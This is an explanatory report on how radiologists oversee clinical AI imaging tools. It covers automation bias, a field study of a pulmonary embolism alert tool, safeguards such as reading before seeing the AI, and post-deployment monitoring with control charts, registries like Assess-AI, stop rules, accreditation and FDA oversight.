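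More accurate tools won't necessarily make oversight easier. In another study in the same 2026 review, 30 radiologists and residents read 120 chest X-rays with AI. A more accurate tool was associated with better readings and with greater readiness to accept its suggestions. As tools improve, they give wrong advice less often, but clinicians may be less prepared for it when they do.

### A clot-detection tool in daily use

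In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied radiologists at work rather than in reader experiments, which take place away from patients. A large US academic health system introduced an FDA-cleared AI tool for pulmonary embolism at eight sites between August 2019 and July 2022. The researchers collected 117,063 scans for suspected clots from 2012 to 2024, with reports signed by 389 radiologists, and had AI readings for 53,880 of the scans.

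When the tool found a clot, it moved the scan up the queue and showed an orange alert with the key image and a heat map colouring the suspicious region. Otherwise, the scan kept its place and had a grey indicator. For the typical radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after the scan was open, so the tool, which was designed for triage, worked mostly as a second opinion.

The next table shows how the AI readings and the signed reports compared, as shares of all scans with an AI reading.

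| | Radiologist reports a clot | Radiologist reports no clot |
|---|---|---|
| AI flags a clot | 8.9% | 1.7% |
| AI flags nothing | 1.6% | 87.8% |

The average radiologist agreed with 84% of the AI's flags and 97% of its all-clears. In absolute terms, radiologists disagreed with almost equal numbers of flags and all-clears. Most scans show no clot, so high agreement on all-clears is to be expected and does not by itself support Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' interpretation that radiologists accept all-clears more readily. A radiologist who reported clots in a random 10% of scans would agree with 90% of the all-clears and 10% of the flags.

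Radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's flags in the first year and about 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. They disagreed with 2% to 3% of all-clears throughout. The researchers suggest that radiologists may have learned from patients' outcomes that the flags were usually right, developed automation bias, or had institutional reasons to agree, such as fear of liability.

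The data fit the first two explanations equally well. Suppose the tool flags 1,000 scans a year, and radiologists reject 300 of the flags in the first year and 120 in the second. If 880 of each year's flags are correct, the radiologists dismissed at least 180 real clots in the first year and may since have become better at judging the flags. If only 700 are correct, every rejection in the first year may have been right, and the radiologists now accept at least 180 false flags a year. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing which flags were correct, but the only diagnosis in the data comes from the radiologist's own report, which can't be used to check the radiologist. Experts could find out by rereading a random sample of flagged scans from each year without seeing the flags or the reports.

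Radiologists appeared to differ widely even after five years, with some rejecting half of the flags and others almost none. Part of that spread must be chance. The median radiologist read 5.4 of these scans a month, or about seven flags a year. If every radiologist had the same 16% chance of rejecting each flag, about 30% of those with seven flags would reject none, and about 9% would reject three or more. Women rejected flags less often than men (11.6% against 18.0%), but this difference may also be due to chance, because it was only just statistically significant and was one of many comparisons. Experience again did not predict how often radiologists rejected flags.

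Second scans within 30 days give limited evidence of what happened after the radiologist and the AI disagreed. When the radiologist had reported a clot and the AI had not, both reported no clot in 54% of second scans, and the radiologist alone again reported one in 31%. When the AI had flagged a clot that the radiologist rejected, both reported no clot in 65% of second scans and both reported one in 31%.

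These percentages correspond to about 48 patients in the first group and 26 in the second. It is also impossible to tell from them who was right the first time, because a clot can dissolve under treatment before the second scan, and a new one can form. Even when the radiologist and the AI had both reported a clot on the first scan, both reported one again on only 36% of second scans. Doctors presumably ordered the second scans for patients they were still worried about, so this group is unusual.

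The paper also reports no change in mortality after the tool arrived, but its figures show that deaths within 30 days rose from 4.3% to 5.1% of patients, a difference too large to be chance. Deaths within a year hardly changed. The later period includes the COVID-19 pandemic and a much larger share of emergency scans, so the rise is not evidence against the tool, but the study does not prove that the tool was safe either. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to use the tool's staggered introduction to estimate its causal effects.

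### Protecting the clinician's own judgement

Having radiologists read the scan before they see the AI's answer is the best supported of the available safeguards, though the evidence is thin. In the first round of the prostate experiment, radiologists committed to a reading before seeing the AI's answer, and adopting that answer corrected 29 errors and introduced 8. The safety net in Germany's PRAIM study also suggests that advice can help after a first decision. Reading first should protect especially against the AI's misses, because a missing mark can't cut short a search the radiologist has already finished. However, a radiologist who expects a second opinion may search less carefully, and a department can't rule this out without checking the first readings.

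In the first round of the prostate study, radiologists read each examination before seeing the AI's answer. In the second, at least 30 days later, they saw its answer from the start. Their accuracy with AI was about the same either way. On the 50 examinations that appeared in both rounds, it was 65.7% when they read first and 64.7% when they did not, with sensitivity of 85.9% and 87.5% respectively. They disagreed with the AI somewhat less often in the second round as a whole, so showing its answer early nudged them towards it.

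That round also tested feedback. Before starting, each radiologist saw their own results from the first round, the AI's results and their results with AI help, and had to answer a question to show that they had read the figures. The feedback made no significant difference to their accuracy. Since the researchers changed the order of reading at the same time, a small benefit from feedback could have offset a small harm from seeing the AI first. The feedback also gave only totals. The prostate experiment did not test feedback on individual cases, such as showing a radiologist the biopsy result beside a mark she had wrongly dismissed, which she can use when she next sees a similar mark.

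Showing clinicians less advice can save them time and attention. In the study by Taib and colleagues, median reading time rose from 25 seconds for mammograms with no marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more. Raising the tool's threshold would reduce the number of marks but leave more cancers unmarked, and readers did worst on unmarked cancers. The researchers advise manufacturers to prioritize reducing missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false marks, but to do so without increasing the number of marks.

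Software can avoid part of this conflict by comparing the finished report with the AI reading and issuing an alert only if the AI found something the report leaves out. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes this as a form of quality control that does not interrupt routine cases. How well it works depends on how many of the alerts are useful. As with a missing flag, the absence of an alert may also mean that the tool never analysed the scan.

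Explanations are the most popular safeguard, but the evidence for them is poor. In a randomised study covered by the same review, systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 to 11.3 percentage points, and adding an explanation did not remove the harm. Explanations that use heat maps also often highlight the wrong place. On chest X-rays, some methods for producing heat maps scored as low as 0.024 to 0.16 for locating the disease, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

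RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) shows that the sham tool in the mammography experiment also displayed a heat map, and readers still followed its wrong suggestions. The experiment had no version without the heat map, so the map may have helped a little or made things worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* argues that an explanation generated after the AI has produced its answer can raise trust without helping people tell right answers from wrong. This seems especially likely in radiology, where a bright patch over a real shadow looks like proof even if the shadow is harmless. A heat map is still useful for showing radiologists where to look, but it becomes a hazard when they treat it as a reason to believe the diagnosis.

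In the field study of the clot tool, agreement was highest among radiologists who inspected the alert image moderately often. Those who hovered over the image for about 26% of alerts agreed with 91% of flags, while those who hovered for 8% and those who hovered for 45% each agreed with about 81%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the least engaged radiologists ignored the tool and the most engaged scrutinised it, but this is a guess. Without a reference standard, the group that agreed most could equally be the best at judging when to trust the tool or the most credulous.

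Dratsch suggests showing the AI's confidence, teaching users how it reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions, but his experiment tested none of these measures. Confidence scores also have a limitation, because an AI that misses a cancer may show no score at that spot.

The nearest evidence on training clinicians to expect AI errors is discouraging. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Half received a language model's unaltered suggestions on six written cases, and the other half received suggestions with serious errors planted in three of the six. The second group reasoned less accurately, so the course evidently didn't fully protect them. The errors might have done more damage without the course, but the trial had no untrained group to test this.

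That trial used planted errors to measure bias, but a department could also use them to train radiologists. The radiologists would read archived scans with some false AI marks and some marks deleted, and then learn which errors had been planted. This would carry little risk if the department kept the altered readings out of live patient care. It would need to include plenty of correct readings, or the exercise might only teach radiologists to distrust the tool. The department could check whether the training worked by testing the radiologists on new cases some months later, alongside colleagues who had not done it.

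### Loss of skill

A radiologist can overrule the AI only as long as she can read the images without it. The most direct evidence that this ability may fade comes from colonoscopy, where a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The study compared colonoscopies they performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced an AI detection tool.

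Clinicians found an adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 226 of 795 unassisted examinations (28.4%) before AI was introduced, and in 145 of 648 unassisted examinations (22.4%) afterwards. The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after adjusting for other factors.

The six-point fall in three months may not be a true loss of skill, though it would be alarming if it were. Patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods. Once the tool was available, doctors may have used it for the patients most likely to have adenomas and examined the others without it, much as German radiologists' choice of viewer distorted the comparison in PRAIM. The endoscopists may also have kept their skill but made less effort without the tool. The review includes no comparable study of radiologists, but it relied on a single selective search, so this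 is weak evidence that none exists.

Trainees face a different danger because they may never learn to read scans unaided. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* notes that when a triage tool moves a scan to the top of the list with an alert, the trainee knows before opening it that there is probably something to find. The trainee then loses the chance to search the images without a hint, which is how radiologists learn to search. Reading scans before seeing the AI's output would restore that chance. Regular sessions without AI would too, and they would also give the department a record of how well its trainees and senior radiologists read alone.

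### Blame for overruling the AI

A radiologist who disagrees with the AI also has to consider how a court would judge the decision. Malpractice law generally compares a doctor's conduct with customary practice, and *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that no settled custom for using AI exists yet. A doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a correct one.

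Radiologists may worry more about dismissing a correct AI flag than about accepting a false one. If a radiologist dismisses a correct flag for a clot and the patient dies, the family's lawyer can use the stored AI reading as a dated record of the warning. A jury may also judge the miss more harshly than if the tool had missed the clot too. If the radiologist accepts a false flag, the patient may take blood thinners for months without anyone discovering the mistake. Radiologists who want to avoid being sued therefore have a reason to accept doubtful flags.

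According to a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol, cited in *Augmentation or erosion?*, NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. Sokol advises clinicians to be able to justify accepting or rejecting a recommendation with reasons other than that it came from AI, and to write those reasons down.

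A radiologist who dismisses a flag from the clot tool might write that the marked dark area is a vein, or that dye had mixed poorly in that artery. This note would help her defend a reasonable dismissal. But if the department asks for a reason only when she overrules the tool, agreeing becomes quicker as well as legally safer. The department should also ask her to note briefly what she saw in the images when she accepts a flag.

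## Monitoring a tool in use and withdrawing it

The reasons radiologists write down for accepting or dismissing flags also help the people who monitor the tool. A tool that passed its local test can get worse even if nobody changes it. In Grampian, an upgrade of the mammography machines roughly tripled the AI's recall rate. New scanners, new protocols, different patients or a new version of the tool can all cause such changes in performance, which engineers call drift. Sometimes a tool stops returning readings, and nobody notices because a missing flag looks like an all-clear.

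### What to record

The practice parameter of the American College of Radiology recommends continuous monitoring, with periodic reports on accuracy, calibration, drift, performance in subgroups and whether the right scans reach the tool. It also wants practices to log, in a standard form, each time a radiologist accepts, rejects or overrides an AI reading. It sets no numbers, so each practice has to choose its own intervals and limits. A workable routine might be:

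1. For every eligible scan, software stores the tool's version and threshold, the scanner and its software version, the protocol, the score, and when the reading arrived, if it did.
2. Each week, someone counts the eligible scans, the readings and the flags for each scanner.
3. Each month, the department compares the AI readings with the signed reports and lists the disagreements.
4. Each quarter, radiologists reread a sample of scans, including some on which the tool and the report agreed.
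5. The governance group compares the results with limits it set before the tool went live.

Monitoring records have to last long enough to be useful. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, ran a monitoring platform at two NHS trusts, using old chest X-rays to simulate live use of two commercial tools. The platform kept its raw data for only 30 days. By the time the researchers extracted the data from one trust, the records of its images and AI outputs were gone. With the same limit, a department that spotted a problem in March and suspected a scanner upgrade in January would no longer have the records to check.

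### A control chart for flags

The cheapest warning of drift is a change in how often the tool flags scans. A control chart shows whether a week's count is further from normal than chance would usually take it:

Expected flags = n × p

Limits = n × p ± 3 × √(n × p × (1 − p))

If a tool reads n scans a week and usually flags a proportion p of them, the expected weekly count of flagged scans is np, with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). For a tool that reads 500 scans a week and normally flags 8% of them, the expected count is 40 and the standard deviation is about 6.1. Limits set three standard deviations either side of the expected count are therefore about 22 and 58. If nothing has changed, a weekly count falls outside these limits about once in eight years.

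One week, after a scanner upgrade, the tool flags 63 scans. That count calls for an investigation, but the chart doesn't show whether any of the flags are wrong. The new images may contain artefacts that the tool flags as disease. They may instead be sharper and show disease that the tool used to miss, or the hospital may have had sicker patients that week.

The obvious next step is to count the flags by scanner. If each of two scanners produced 250 of the scans, the department would expect about 20 flags from each. If 45 of the 63 flags come from the upgraded scanner and 18 from the other, the upgrade is the likely cause. A radiologist then has to read the 45 flagged scans and a sample of the unflagged scans from the upgraded scanner.

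A chart like this is slow to pick up small changes. If the flag rate rises from 8% to 10%, only about one week in ten will cross the upper limit. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is quicker because it carries each week's excess forward:

New total = old total + this week's flags − 45, but never below zero

The total stays near zero at the usual 40 flags a week, but at 50 it grows by about five each week and passes a limit of 20 after about five weeks.

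Luis and colleagues used a version that adjusts for the patient's age and sex. To look for a doubling in the odds of a flag, it updates the total after every scan:

Added if the tool flags the scan = log[2 ÷ (1 + p)]

Subtracted if it doesn't = log(1 + p)

Now p is the tool's usual chance of flagging a patient of that age and sex. A flag adds 0.64 if p is 5% but only 0.29 if p is 50%, so a run of elderly patients with many findings is less likely to set off an alarm.

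At the one trust with usable data, most findings stayed stable. The charts signalled drift in three findings for one tool and one for the other, although neither manufacturer had updated its product. These may be false alarms, because each chart had about a 5% chance of one and the researchers did not correct for the number of charts. Charting forty findings in both directions would produce about four false alarms even without drift.

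The platform also flagged 78 of 898 images as unusual. The researchers had set the limit so that just under a tenth of the images would exceed it whatever their quality, so the count means little. The more useful finding is that most of the 78 had real problems, such as a badly positioned patient.

Small departments need to count flags over longer intervals. With 50 scans a week and a flag rate of 8%, the expected weekly count is four and the lower limit is below zero, so the count would never fall below the limit even if the tool stopped flagging scans altogether. Counting over four weeks gives limits of about 5 and 27.

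Counting flags also won't reveal any change that leaves the total the same. Suppose 30 of the 40 weekly flags used to be correct and now only 20 are, because the tool misses ten real cases and flags ten healthy patients instead. The weekly count is still 40, so a chart of it would show no change.

### What Mayo Clinic found

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the few detailed accounts of monitoring in daily practice. Mayo Clinic has released 17 imaging algorithms that it developed itself, mostly to outline organs, take measurements or process images. Together they run more than 10,000 times a week. One, which measures body composition, accounts for about 8,000 of those runs, while three others run three or four times a week.

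At Mayo, software alerts the IT staff every day to failed jobs and high memory use. Each week, the team checks run counts, failures, scanner settings and patient characteristics, partly with control charts. For each algorithm's yearly review, the team asks users what they think of it. Mayo released its first algorithm in 2019 but only began this monitoring in earnest in 2024. Before that, the team often learned of missing results from the radiologists who were waiting for them.

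Two algorithms' weekly run counts fell to zero. One maps nerve fibres in the brain from MRI scans. It stopped because someone had renamed the scan series that the routing software looked for, and staff ran it by hand until they fixed the routing rule. The other outlines the prostate for radiotherapy planning. A change in the hospital's systems had cut off its images, and Mayo retired it because a similar model was already in use elsewhere.

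A third chart showed that users had accepted or rejected a suspiciously high number of results. A new user who wanted kidney stone measurements had been clicking on body composition results by mistake. This mattered because accepting a result lets it into the patient's record.

The fourth problem took longest to understand. An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck kept failing, and each failure that staff reported looked different. Only the yearly review showed that most of the failures came from the very large images and thin slices produced by new photon-counting CT scanners. Some jobs ran for over an hour before crashing. Specialists finished the outline in a median of 19 minutes when the algorithm worked, compared with 44 minutes without it. Mayo stopped sending those images to the algorithm and began developing a new model.

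These four problems were failures of delivery, compatibility and use, not losses of accuracy in the usual sense. Local testing before launch would have missed most of them because they arose later. For three algorithms, Mayo also keeps the outlines that specialists have corrected. These could reveal a decline in accuracy, but Cook and colleagues report no such results.

The paper also doesn't report how much money or staff time the monitoring took. It has 24 authors, and the team uses commercial alert and dashboard software, so a small hospital could hardly copy the whole system. But almost anyone could send a weekly email listing how often each algorithm had run, and that email helped the team catch two of the four problems.

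### Assess-AI

Hospitals that can't build their own monitoring system can join Assess-AI, a registry that the American College of Radiology introduced in late 2024. According to the college's *Assess-AI FAQs*, each site submits its AI readings, the radiologists' reports, patient demographics and scan details. The site must remove identifying details other than the scan date before submission.

To check the AI readings, the registry uses a large language model to read each radiologist's report and answer a set question, such as whether the radiologist reports bleeding inside the skull. The College calls the answer "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist has checked it. The registry then calculates how often the AI readings agree with these answers, and shows each site how its results compare with those of similar facilities and with the national figures.

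Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten (2026), in *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI*, describe how a department might use it. If concordance falls, staff can filter the results by scanner and software version to see whether an upgrade explains the drop. A radiologist can then open the cases of disagreement locally, with the images, the report and the AI reading side by side. All three work for the College or hold office in it.

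The American College of Radiology says the registry covers 12 uses, including brain haemorrhage, lung clots, collapsed lungs, neck fractures, bone age and breast density. The College's announcement does not give the number of participating sites or any results on how the tools perform. *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*, in Radiology Business, gives a figure of 22 health systems with 965 facilities, but this refers to ARCH-AI, the College's recognition scheme, which does not by itself measure any tool's accuracy.

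The best evidence on the method comes from outside the registry. In *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025) used nine language models to read the reports of 29,766 head CT scans from 14 hospitals. A commercial haemorrhage tool had analysed all of the scans. Two radiologists then read the conclusions of 1,726 reports, mostly ones where the tool and the language models disagreed. They found 236 (14%) too incomplete or ambiguous to classify, such as those that read only "no change". The language models often mistook scalp bruising for bleeding inside the skull.

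The choice of language model changed the haemorrhage tool's measured performance. The tool's Matthews correlation coefficient was 0.52 when judged against GPT-4o's reading of the reports and 0.57 when judged against a majority vote of all nine models. The tool and the scans were the same, so a registry that replaces its language model could report drift in tools that haven't changed.

Small errors in the language model's reading of reports distort the tool's measured sensitivity most when disease is rare. Suppose 500 of 10,000 patients have a bleed and the tool finds 450, a sensitivity of 90%. If the language model misreads 1% of the 9,500 negative reports as positive, it adds 95 false bleeds to the count, and the tool will appear to have missed nearly all of them. The tool's measured sensitivity then drops to about 76%.

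Flanders and colleagues also describe a larger study by Rohren and colleagues, in which GPT-4o read 332,809 head CT reports from 37 practices. A manual check of 200 scans found only one bleed that the model had overlooked in a report, and no ambiguous reports. That is encouraging, but the researchers drew all 200 from scans that the haemorrhage tool had flagged, so the check provides little evidence about the much larger number of negative reports.

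### Why concordance can rise as care gets worse

Even a perfect language model could only show what the radiologist wrote, and in most departments the radiologist has seen the AI reading first. Flanders and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their data. If automation bias leads radiologists to copy more of the tool's errors, concordance between the tool and their reports goes up.

In this invented example, a tool reads 10,000 scans a year, of which 1,000 show a clot. Every year it misses 100 clots and wrongly flags 450 scans that show none. The radiologists' only errors are those they copy from the tool, but by the third year they copy more of them.

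| | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Clots the tool missed and radiologists caught | 80 | 50 |
| False flags that radiologists rejected | 400 | 250 |
| Concordance | 95.2% | 97.0% |
| Tool's sensitivity, judged by the reports | 92.2% | 95.7% |
| Tool's true sensitivity | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Wrong reports | 70 | 250 |

The tool has not changed and the number of wrong reports has more than tripled, but a dashboard would show the tool steadily improving and radiologists agreeing with it more often. Comparing the site with others may not help, because their radiologists may be copying the same tool's readings.

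The NHS pilot showed this ambiguity in practice. Four readers at each trust accepted or rejected AI readings of 180 chest X-rays over ten sessions. Agreement with the AI didn't rise at one trust, but at the second it rose from about 71% in the first session to about 83% in the last, according to the fitted model. One of the four readers at the second trust agreed less over time, and none crossed the limits on their individual charts. The abstract says the rise suggests "evolving automation bias", but Luis and colleagues concede later in the paper that the readers may have learned when the tool was right. As in the US field study of the clot tool, the data can't show which explanation is right without the correct answers.

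Tools that draft reports will make the problem worse. When a radiologist edits a draft and signs it, the signed report is partly the AI's text, so comparing it with the draft mostly measures how much the radiologist changed. The American College of Radiology said in mid-2026 that it was working on adding these tools to Assess-AI.

### Finding the errors that agreement hides

Nina Kottler, now chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, suggests a partial remedy in *Emerging Insights on Generative AI in Radiology, Clinical Governance and Post-Deployment Monitoring* (Hall, 2026). A language model compares all the reports with the AI readings, and radiologists then review a sample of the agreements as well as the disagreements. The department uses the errors they find to estimate the total for the whole year.

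Shared errors take less work to find among the scans that the tool and the radiologists agree are positive than among those they agree are negative. In the third year of the example, they agree on 1,100 positive scans, but 200 of these show no clot. A random sample of 100 agreed positives would contain about 18 false alarms, which a radiologist could find in about eight hours at five minutes a scan. They also agree on 8,600 negative scans, but 50 of these do show a clot. A random sample of 100 agreed negatives would have a 44% chance of containing at least one missed clot. Reviewing 500 would take about 42 hours and find about three missed clots.

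So reviewers can find accepted false flags with fairly little work, but finding shared misses takes much more. A department can improve its chances of finding shared misses by adding negative scans that scored just below the threshold, or scans of patients who later came back with a clot. These extra cases have to stay out of the scaled-up estimate, because they contain more errors than a random sample would. Reviewers should read each scan before they see the report or the AI reading.

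Pathology results and later diagnoses let a hospital check the tool's readings without relying on the radiologist's report. A biopsy shows whether a suspicious lump was cancer, and hospital records show whether a patient with a clear scan was treated for a clot the next week. But doctors mostly biopsy patients whose scans looked abnormal, so pathology reveals false alarms sooner than misses. If patients go to a different hospital, their later diagnoses are missing from the records, and in breast screening a missed cancer may not be found for two years.

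The department can also hide the AI reading on a random tenth of scans until the radiologist has saved a first report. If radiologists disagree with the tool on 5% of these scans but only 3% of the others, seeing the AI reading is changing their reports. About 1,000 scans with the reading hidden would usually be enough to detect a gap that size. The department can't tell from the gap whether the change is for the better, so experts still have to read some of the scans where the first report and the tool disagree. Patients lose little, because the radiologist sees the AI reading before signing and can still correct the report.

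### When to suspend or retire a tool

Once a tool is part of the daily routine, there is always a reason to wait another month before switching it off. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, therefore advises departments to decide in advance which events require them to reassess or suspend a tool. The practice parameter likewise wants the governance group's minutes to include the criteria for going back to an earlier version or retiring a tool. For the clot tool, the rules might look like this (the entries are invented):

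| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| More than 5% of eligible scans in a day have no reading | IT staff investigate that day and tell the radiologists |
| Weekly flags fall outside the control limits | A radiologist reviews flagged and unflagged scans from each scanner |
| The tool, a scanner or a scanner's software changes | The department repeats a short local test |
| Quarterly review finds that the tool flagged 40 or fewer of 50 clots | The governance group investigates and decides within a week whether to suspend |
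| An AI reading may have contributed to serious harm | The clinical lead suspends the tool and reports to the manufacturer |
| The fault returns after a repair, or another tool does the job better | The governance group retires the tool |

The limit of 40 clots in the fourth row is deliberately looser than the rule for accepting the tool, which required the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity to be at least 80%. With 50 clots a quarter, a tool that still finds 90% of them would fail the acceptance rule in more than half of quarters but would flag 40 or fewer clots in only about 2%. A tool whose sensitivity had dropped to 75% would flag 40 or fewer in about 84% of quarters.

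The parameter's specific stop rules all concern children. It advises practices to consider rules for stopping use of a tool if its performance on children drops significantly, if children's scans repeatedly go to the wrong tool, or if radiologists keep overriding its readings of children. These rules are sensible because many tools were built for adults, but a department needs rules for its adult patients too.

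Under the parameter, each practice also decides who may take a tool offline. That person, or a deputy, has to be reachable at night and at weekends. Radiologists need to know at once when the tool is off and have a plan for working without it. For instance, if the tool was sorting the worklist by urgency, someone has to identify the urgent scans another way.

Suspending a tool protects only future patients, so the department also has to decide which earlier scans to reread. Without logs, it would have to reread all of them or none. If the logs show that the tool began missing clots on one scanner after an upgrade on 3 March, radiologists can start with that scanner's unflagged scans from that date onward.

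Some tools should be withdrawn because nobody uses them, but use is hard to measure. Mayo found that counting how often a tool runs overstates use, because the software processes scans whether or not anyone looks at the result. Counting the results that radiologists formally accept or reject understates use, because they can read a measurement without clicking anything.

### What accreditation will inspect

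On 1 December 2026 the American College of Radiology announced what it calls the world's first accreditation programme for radiology facilities that use AI. According to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026), ten pilot sites will start in early 2027. The programme will assess governance, security and privacy, technical integration, local acceptance testing, staff training and continuous monitoring. Facilities will have to keep an inventory of their AI tools. The programme will also cover some tools that the FDA doesn't regulate as devices.

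This should be a step up from ARCH-AI, in which facilities attest that they follow good practice. Becker's Hospital Review's *American College of Radiology to establish AI accreditation program* describes ARCH-AI as a precursor to accreditation. But the list above mostly covers what a facility does, so a hospital could meet every item with a tool that performs poorly on its patients, provided it had tested and monitored the tool and recorded its decisions. How much accreditation protects patients will depend on whether assessors ask what the hospital did about bad results. The College also has a commercial interest, because it sells Assess-AI and includes contributing to it in the criteria for ARCH-AI.

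### What the FDA requires

US regulation puts the main duty to monitor a device after sale on its manufacturer. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, notes that FDA and EU rules both require surveillance by manufacturers. For hospitals, it points to standards and frameworks that stress the importance of monitoring. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices takes a "total product life cycle" approach, from development through management after sale. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* nevertheless describes the agency's oversight after sale as limited, consisting of measures such as adverse event reports and required follow-up studies. It adds that radiology practices have no obligation to monitor performance continuously, and that the American College of Radiology hopes Assess-AI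 will eventually influence legislation.

Adverse event reports are poorly suited to AI imaging tools because the tools' failures are harder to notice than, for example, a pump stopping. If a tool doesn't flag a clot and the radiologist misses it too, the case looks like an ordinary human error, if anyone discovers it at all. This gap would matter more if the FDA let some tools skip premarket clearance in return for monitoring after sale, as one manufacturer has asked it to do.

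### Whether private practices can afford it

Kottler tells Hall that monitoring in private practice is "absolutely doable", but she is not a neutral source on what a small practice can manage, because her company develops AI tools and grew out of a very large practice. Flanders and colleagues say that checking AI readings by hand takes a prohibitive amount of time and expertise, and that radiologists often resist requests to verify them during their shifts. Luis and colleagues add that many hospitals lack the computer systems and specialist staff for monitoring, and they leave cost to future studies.

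Collecting the data is no longer the main expense. Assess-AI charges a practice with up to five radiologists and five locations $1,500, plus a one-time $500 registration fee. The largest practices pay $12,500. Coombs and colleagues say that staff time is concentrated around a tool's launch and later changes, such as scanner upgrades, but they do not report how many hours the work takes.

Expert review takes more time. Suppose a practice with four radiologists reads 50 scans for suspected clots a week, or 2,600 a year, and disagrees with its tool on 3.3% of them, as radiologists did in the large US field study. Reviewing those 86 scans, plus 100 on which the radiologist and the tool both found a clot and 100 on which neither did, would take about 24 hours a year at five minutes each. The practice could manage that for one tool. Reviewing ten such tools would take 240 hours, or six weeks of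 a radiologist's time, and would still find few of the clots that both the radiologists and the tool had missed.

A small practice could reasonably run fewer tools and concentrate its review on the ones whose misses would do the most harm. It can count readings and flags for the rest with almost no effort, and check the registry to see whether other sites with the same product and scanner have noticed a change. If it can't spare a day or two a year to review a tool that radiologists rely on for urgent findings, it has a good reason not to run that tool.
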